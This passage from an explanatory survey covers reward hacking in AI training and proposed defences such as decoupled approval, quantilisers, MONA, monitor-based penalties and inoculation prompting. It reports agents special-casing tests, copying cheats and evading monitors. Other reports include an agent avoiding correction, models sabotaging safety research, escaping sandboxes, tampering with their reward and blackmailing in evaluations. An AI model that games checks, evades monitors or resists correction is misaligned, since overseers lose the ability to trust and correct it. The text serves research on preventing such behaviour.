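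Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such mismatches in five collections of Lean problems used to test AI. Automated checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 were faults that a computer could certify, such as statements with counterexamples. Other statements were *vacuous*, meaning they were true only because no case met their conditions. For example, a theorem about stays that end before they begin would be vacuous, and any booking program would satisfy it. Many of the findings may be minor, but the audit shows that a valid proof can establish very little.

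Agents can also create the mismatch. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, agents redefined the symbols in theorems so that unproved conjectures became trivially true, and the grader accepted the proofs.

Even so, it is much better for the weakness to be in the statement. The hotel's statement might be five lines long, and a careful person can read it once, before training begins. With tests or a judge, people would have to anticipate every program the agent might write. Using a formal statement helps most when people write it and the agent can't change it. It helps less when an AI also translates the task into formal language, or when the goal, such as good medical advice, has no agreed formal statement.

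### Copying rejected cheats

Exploits can spread among agents even when a judge rejects nearly all of them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received one of Zhong and colleagues' programming problems with a faulty test, and instructions that forbade special-casing. In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work.

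In one experiment, an AI reviewer decided whether to accept each submission. It approved only one of 172 cheats. Each cheat then appeared in the record with the reviewer's verdict, where another agent could read it. Of the 172 agents that read such an entry, 59 cheated (34%). In a separate experiment with an empty record, 4 of 68 agents cheated (6%).

Agents copied cheats much more often when the record showed approval. In another experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat that the record marked as accepted. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater reduced this to 68%. Agents seem to have treated the label as permission, but they could still learn a method from a rejected cheat. That method was unusually useful here because no honest program could pass the faulty test. Agents may copy rejected cheats less often when honest work can succeed.

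Warnings from honest agents were more useful if they came early. After reading a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record had already marked it as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

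Most of these experiments used one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The results are strong evidence that rejecting an exploit doesn't stop it from spreading among agents that are inclined to copy. That inclination varies between agents, and a reviewer can't change it by judging more accurately.

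### When the remaining weakness does harm

Every evaluator makes some mistakes, and training can tolerate many of them. Suppose a judge accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones with probability $\rho^-$, whatever the answers look like. A right answer then earns more than a wrong one by an average of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

If the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, $J$ is 0.7. Training still favours right answers, but the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers is 70% of what a perfect judge would give. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions. The model's accuracy rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% under correct rewards.

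Errors that a policy can learn to cause are far more dangerous. In another experiment, the verifier wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first.

Verifiers that give too much credit also tend to do more harm than those that give too little. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared four flawed verifiers with an exact one and found that, as mistakes in ranking answers increased, the damage grew 2.3 times as steeply with the generous verifiers as with the strict ones.

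A weakness is therefore fairly harmless if the policy almost never produces the behaviour that triggers it, if the evaluator accepts that behaviour no more often than ordinary work, or if honest work is easier. For example, xVerify does not check reasoning, but this is harmless on whole-number problems because honest work is easier there. All three conditions can change. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, notes that training a policy against a verifier changes what the verifier later has to judge. Harder tasks reduce the advantage of honest work, and an agent that plans can look for a weakness it has never triggered by chance.

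The harm an evaluator's mistakes can cause also matters. If an exploit causes small, visible losses, developers can find it and repair the evaluator before it does much damage. They may not get that chance if an agent has loosened the safety limits on an electricity grid or taken control of the cameras. Even the hotel is less protected than it seems, because guests who are undercharged by a night are unlikely to complain.

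## Agents with less reason to exploit the evaluator

A weakness in an evaluator does little harm if the agent has nothing to gain from exploiting it. Several proposals therefore change the agent or its training instead of making the evaluator smarter. Older proposals mostly concern tampering by agents that plan, while developers have tried the newer ones on language models.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

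An agent that plans for reward edits its log because it predicts that the edit will increase its reward. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a design that removes this incentive, and Everitt and colleagues analyse it in their work on reward tampering. In this design, the agent predicts what each plan would do to the world, then scores that outcome with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function.

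Their example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

$$R = \theta_d \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_r \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

Two tiles store $\theta_d$ and $\theta_r$, and stepping on a tile switches its value between 1 and −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the values start the wrong way round. The user stands on the agent's direct route and corrects both values if the agent passes. With one diamond and two rocks in the grid, the possible results score as follows:

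| Reward function | Diamond only | Rocks only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial ($\theta_d=-1$, $\theta_r=1$) | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Corrected ($\theta_d=1$, $\theta_r=-1$) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Tampered ($\theta_d=1$, $\theta_r=1$) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An agent that maximises the reward it will receive can choose from the whole table. It switches the diamond value to 1 and collects everything, for a reward of 3. An agent that uses its present reward function compares only the numbers in the top row, so it ignores the tiles and plans to collect the rocks.

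How the agent treats the user depends on whether it is designed to anticipate changes to its reward function. Suppose it foresees that a correction would make it remove the rocks and fetch the diamond. Under its current reward function, that outcome is worth −1, while the rocks are worth 2. So although the agent never edits the function itself, it walks around the user to avoid being corrected.

Designers can instead make the agent plan as if its current reward function will never change. The agent then expects a correction to make no difference, so it has no reason to detour around the user. It passes the user, receives the corrected function, and collects the diamond as intended. But it also has no reason to seek the user out, so if the user stood in a far corner of the grid, it would go on collecting rocks.

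These conclusions depend on assumptions that are easy to miss, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. An agent that foresees corrections might also alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

The hotel's agent could use this design by predicting the state of the program after each plan and running the current ten tests on it. Editing the log would gain it nothing, but copying four dates would still score ten. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward. The design also applies only to planning, so if a model edited the log during training, the update would still reinforce the edit.

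### Valuing the world rather than the signal

An agent that leaves its reward function alone can still tamper with the function's inputs. In a second grid by Everitt and colleagues, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward function counts the diamonds it sees in the goal area. The agent can visit a special tile to stick a small picture of a diamond on its camera lens. The plan with the highest observed reward is to cover the whole view with pictures and then walk to the goal area.

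In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that score the whole history of their actions and observations. The history includes the visits to the special tile, so a suitable function could disregard any diamonds that appear afterwards. Everitt and colleagues show that such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. The result is of limited use, because a designer who could write the function may not need an agent that learns. In their grid, for example, one function that works gives reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and stops.

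In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed basing reward on what the agent believes about the world. To predict its future observations, the agent has to keep track of where the diamonds really are, because the pictures can come off the lens. If reward is computed from those beliefs, a fake diamond earns nothing because the agent knows it put the picture there, and a delusion box would be equally useless.

Designers then have to supply a model of the world that contains the right facts and a reward function that can read them, and both are difficult. Training a model to predict observations does not push it to represent anything that no observation could reveal. If the hotel's agent observes test results but never a guest's bill, its model may describe the tests in detail and omit the guest of 2028.

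Reading the model is harder still. Suppose the model is 90% confident that the diamond has arrived and stores this belief as (0.9, 0.1). After further training it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function that still read the first number would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans with its present model has no reason to cause such a change, but routine retraining could. In a large neural network, nobody knows in advance which numbers encode the diamond. Christiano and colleagues posed this problem with their vault, and Hibbard's proposal needs a solution to it.

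### Reward as evidence about an uncertain goal

In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person knows the goal and the agent does not. Both do well only if the agent achieves it, so the agent treats the person's behaviour as evidence of what to do.

Suppose the agent in the grid thinks that the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks. It can deliver one kind, worth 1 if the user wants it and −1 if not. Guessing is worth 0 on average, and asking a reliable user first is worth 1. If the agent writes the instruction "diamonds" itself, it learns nothing about what the user wants, just as it would learn nothing from editing its score, so its average stays at 0. This agent has a positive reason to find the user, which an agent that plans by its present function lacks.

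In 2016, Everitt and Hutter proposed a related design, called value reinforcement learning, in which the evidence is the reward signal. A rule against tampering lets the agent take an action only if the reward it predicts matches what its beliefs about the world and the goal imply. The designers don't need to list the forms that tampering might take. Suppose the hotel's agent thinks a repair has an even chance of being good, and that honest scoring gives good repairs 1 and bad ones 0. It should then expect a score of 1 half the time. If it plans to edit the log, it predicts a score of 1 every time, so the rule forbids the edit.

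All these designs rely on the agent's assumptions about how the evidence relates to the goal. The agent can't check those assumptions against data, because it never observes the intended reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving these assumptions from the idea that people act roughly rationally, but Everitt and colleagues point out that data the agent has corrupted need not fit that pattern.

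Wrong assumptions can also make the agent ignore a genuine correction. Suppose it is 99% sure that the user wants rocks and believes that corrections are right 90% of the time. After one correction, the odds fall from 99:1 to 11:1, so the agent is still 92% sure and carries on. If it treats each correction as independent, it needs three before it thinks diamonds are more likely. If it suspects that they all come from the same misunderstanding, it may need many more.

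An agent that seeks information might also get it by unpleasant means, such as interrogating the user. One variant removes some of this incentive by having the agent estimate which reward function people would have chosen if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Manipulating people can't change the answer, but the agent may then disregard a real correction that people would not have made under that policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining such learning with the earlier indifference to change, so that the agent doesn't resist if people replace the learning process itself.

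### Approval for actions the agent did not take

The designs described so far require an agent that plans with explicit beliefs or reward functions. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed *decoupled approval* in 2020 for agents trained by trial and error. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the evaluator about the other. Training then uses the evaluator's answer to adjust the probability of the action the agent asked about.

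Suppose the evaluator gives an approval of 0.8 for honest work and 0 for tampering, but whenever the agent tampers, every approval reads 1. Ordinary training sees 0.8 for honest work and 1 for tampering, so it reinforces tampering. If the agent tampers in a fraction $p$ of runs, decoupling changes the average approvals to

$$\text{honest work: } 0.8(1-p)+p, \qquad \text{tampering: } p.$$

The difference is $0.8(1-p)$, which favours honest work unless the agent already tampers every time. Tampering still inflates the approvals, but equally for both actions, so it doesn't affect the comparison. In REALab, where the agent can push the blocks that store its reward, Uesato and colleagues found that decoupled approval avoided the tampering that standard methods learned.

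The result depends on the corruption being the same whatever the agent asks about. A more targeted attack might get tampering approved and everything else rejected. The averages would then be $0.8(1-p)$ for honest work and $p$ for tampering, so honest work would have the higher average only while $p$ is below about 0.44. Training could still eliminate this attack if it started out rare, but would entrench it if it was already common.

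Decoupling also doesn't correct mistakes in the approval itself. A hotel manager who would approve a special-cased program will also approve a proposal to write one. The evaluator has to judge an action without seeing its results, so a test suite can't provide the approval unless someone carries out that action somewhere safe.

### Choosing less aggressively

Another approach is to keep a flawed score but optimise it less strongly. In 2016 Jessica Taylor described the *quantiliser*, an agent that starts from a base policy people already consider fairly safe. It ranks the base policy's possible actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, instead of taking the best.

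A quantiliser makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the base policy does, so its expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the base policy's. Suppose the base policy would edit the log once in a million attempts. A maximiser does it every time, whereas a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ does it at most once in 10,000. The bound holds however large the evaluator's errors are, even if they are heavy-tailed.

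The guarantee is much weaker for common exploits. If 1% of the base policy's attempts are honest repairs and 5% are special-cased, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ returns an honest repair 10% of the time and a special-cased one 50% of the time. Lowering $q$ increases both the value the quantiliser can achieve and the harm it can do. Rare harm also accumulates over many choices, so an agent that edits its log once in 10,000 attempts will probably do so within a busy year.

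Developers of language models more often penalise departures from the base policy by maximising the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from that policy. The best policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the answer's reward, and rescales. If editing the log scores 10, everything else scores 6, and the base policy edits the log once in a million attempts, the best policy edits it about 0.3% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.8% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$. The penalty therefore protects against reward hacking only if developers set $\beta$ high enough for the largest error in the score, and with heavy-tailed errors it may not protect at all.

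### Shorter horizons

Another approach targets exploits that need preparation. In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with rewards that arrive later, but MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be. This amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0 in the return and adding the overseer's approval to the reward.

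In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests and then a program to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write easy tests, because the reward for passing also reinforced the choice of tests. Under MONA that reward didn't reinforce the choice, so the model was rewarded for writing easy tests only if the overseer approved of them. In another experiment, an agent in a simple grid received reward for pushing boxes into a hole. A camera was meant to stop it after one box, and under ordinary training the agent learned to block the camera first. MONA removed the incentive to spend steps on blocking the camera.

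The overseer only has to avoid rewarding the preparation for an exploit. It has an advantage over a smarter evaluator because it doesn't need to detect the exploit itself. However, the agent loses useful long-term strategies that the overseer can't recognise, and it can still use any exploit that earns reward within one step, such as editing the log.

### Cleaning up the training tasks

None of these designs fully describes how developers train their most capable agents. In practice, much of the work is keeping exploits out of training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this work in unusual detail. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. The model had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

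By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged over 10% for exploits, broken tasks or faulty configuration. The flagged environments returned only after repair. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms. Xiaomi takes a similar approach with its MiMo models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that searched the environments for exploits after each round of repairs until it could find no more, though it may have missed some.

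Developers can also penalise exploits as they happen. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model to write code, answer medical questions and write biographies. They monitored it for reward hacking with either another language model or a detector that read the trained model's internal activity. In the coding task, the trained model often learned to evade the monitor and kept hacking.

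A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict its usefulness. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes did at least as well as real monitors of similar or greater accuracy, because the model couldn't learn to cause random mistakes. More frequent or heavier penalties reduced hacking further but also led to more evasion. Adding easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor, as one would expect if models mostly hack tasks they can't do honestly. In some cases, applying these lessons to the other two tasks brought hacking down to its level before training, so evasion is a serious risk but not inevitable.

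### When exploits spread into other misbehaviour

Some exploits will get past any such effort, so it matters what else a model learns from them. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They took a pretrained model, taught it about possible exploits through documents or prompts, and trained it in real Anthropic coding environments that they knew were vulnerable. As the model learned to reward hack, it also misbehaved in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When it worked on code for research into detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

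After further training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as an agent. Good chat answers therefore don't show that such training has fixed a model.

Anthropic later found similar evidence at a larger scale when it trained a reward-seeking model using 80 real environments with known exploits. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated computer, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own reward function. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did none of this to the same degree. Anthropic suspects that exploits left in its training contributed to real security incidents in 2026, though it doubts they were the only cause.

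### Asking for the exploit

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to the training prompt that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour. Their model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. A model that exploits a test after being told that this is acceptable is following instructions, so it is less likely to generalise towards breaking them.

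Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed that the technique can also reduce the exploit itself. They trained a small Qwen model to imitate programs that passed one visible test by special-casing it. During training, the prompt asked for code that worked only on that test. They then removed the request and checked the model's programs on the visible test and two hidden ones. With two of the four requests they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than before training, even though every training example was an exploit. It probably learned to follow instructions and format code without learning to special-case tests by default.

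A simple calculation suggests why training on an exploit changes a model less when an instruction already makes the exploit likely. If a single weight controls the probability $p$ of an exploit along a logistic curve, training on an example of the exploit moves the weight in proportion to $1-p$. The weight moves by 0.99 units if the model exploits 1% of the time, but by only 0.10 if an instruction has already raised that rate to 90%.

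This explanation fits four of five comparisons, in which requests that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training also inoculated better (correlations between 0.57 and 0.90). In the fifth, the requests inoculated a Qwen model even though none of them had made it special-case the tests at all before training, so an instruction's effect on immediate behaviour is not the whole mechanism.

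The wording of an inoculation prompt can matter a great deal. In a test on flattery, telling the model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct worked well, but "respond as if" worked much less well. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that a statement phrased like the inoculation prompt can bring back the misbehaviour even if the statement means the opposite. Another study attributes part of the benefit to training with any fixed prompt, but unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones in experiments by Wichers and colleagues.

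### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Wichers and colleagues trained their models on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own examples, so an inoculation prompt, which invites exploits, can lead the model to find them sooner. Anthropic has still used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Results elsewhere are mixed.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced MacDiarmid and colleagues' central result on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. Models that learned to reward hack did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training. Jose and Stastny combined several tests of misbehaviour into one score, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its role. Reward hacking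 clearly raised this score. With an inoculation prompt, models that hacked scored about the same as models that had never hacked.

However, a separate replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models it tested. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a reward hacking rate of 49.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 53.6% when the prompt prohibited hacking. Inoculation reduced hacking only partly and inconsistently in that study. The evidence that inoculation can limit the spread of misbehaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents exploits.

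Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance, so that the protection would survive training that its developers didn't control. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then praised reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. Its combined scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated beliefs may therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from later training.

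The documents worked better when they created a new association. After the researchers invented a link between reward hacking and particular ethical views, models that learned to hack also adopted those views. The difficulty seems to be overriding the models' existing association between cheating and bad character.

This distinction matters for a tentative proposal in Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*. Developers would prepare a harmless form of reward-seeking for the model to adopt if training on exploits changed its motives, much as a dam's spillway gives floodwater a safe route. Once the model was in use, they might reduce cheating by satisfying that desire with little effort. It might be easier to teach the model a new motive than to reverse what it already associates with cheating, but the new motive would still have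 to compete with that association. The model could also describe the harmless motive perfectly while learning a different one.
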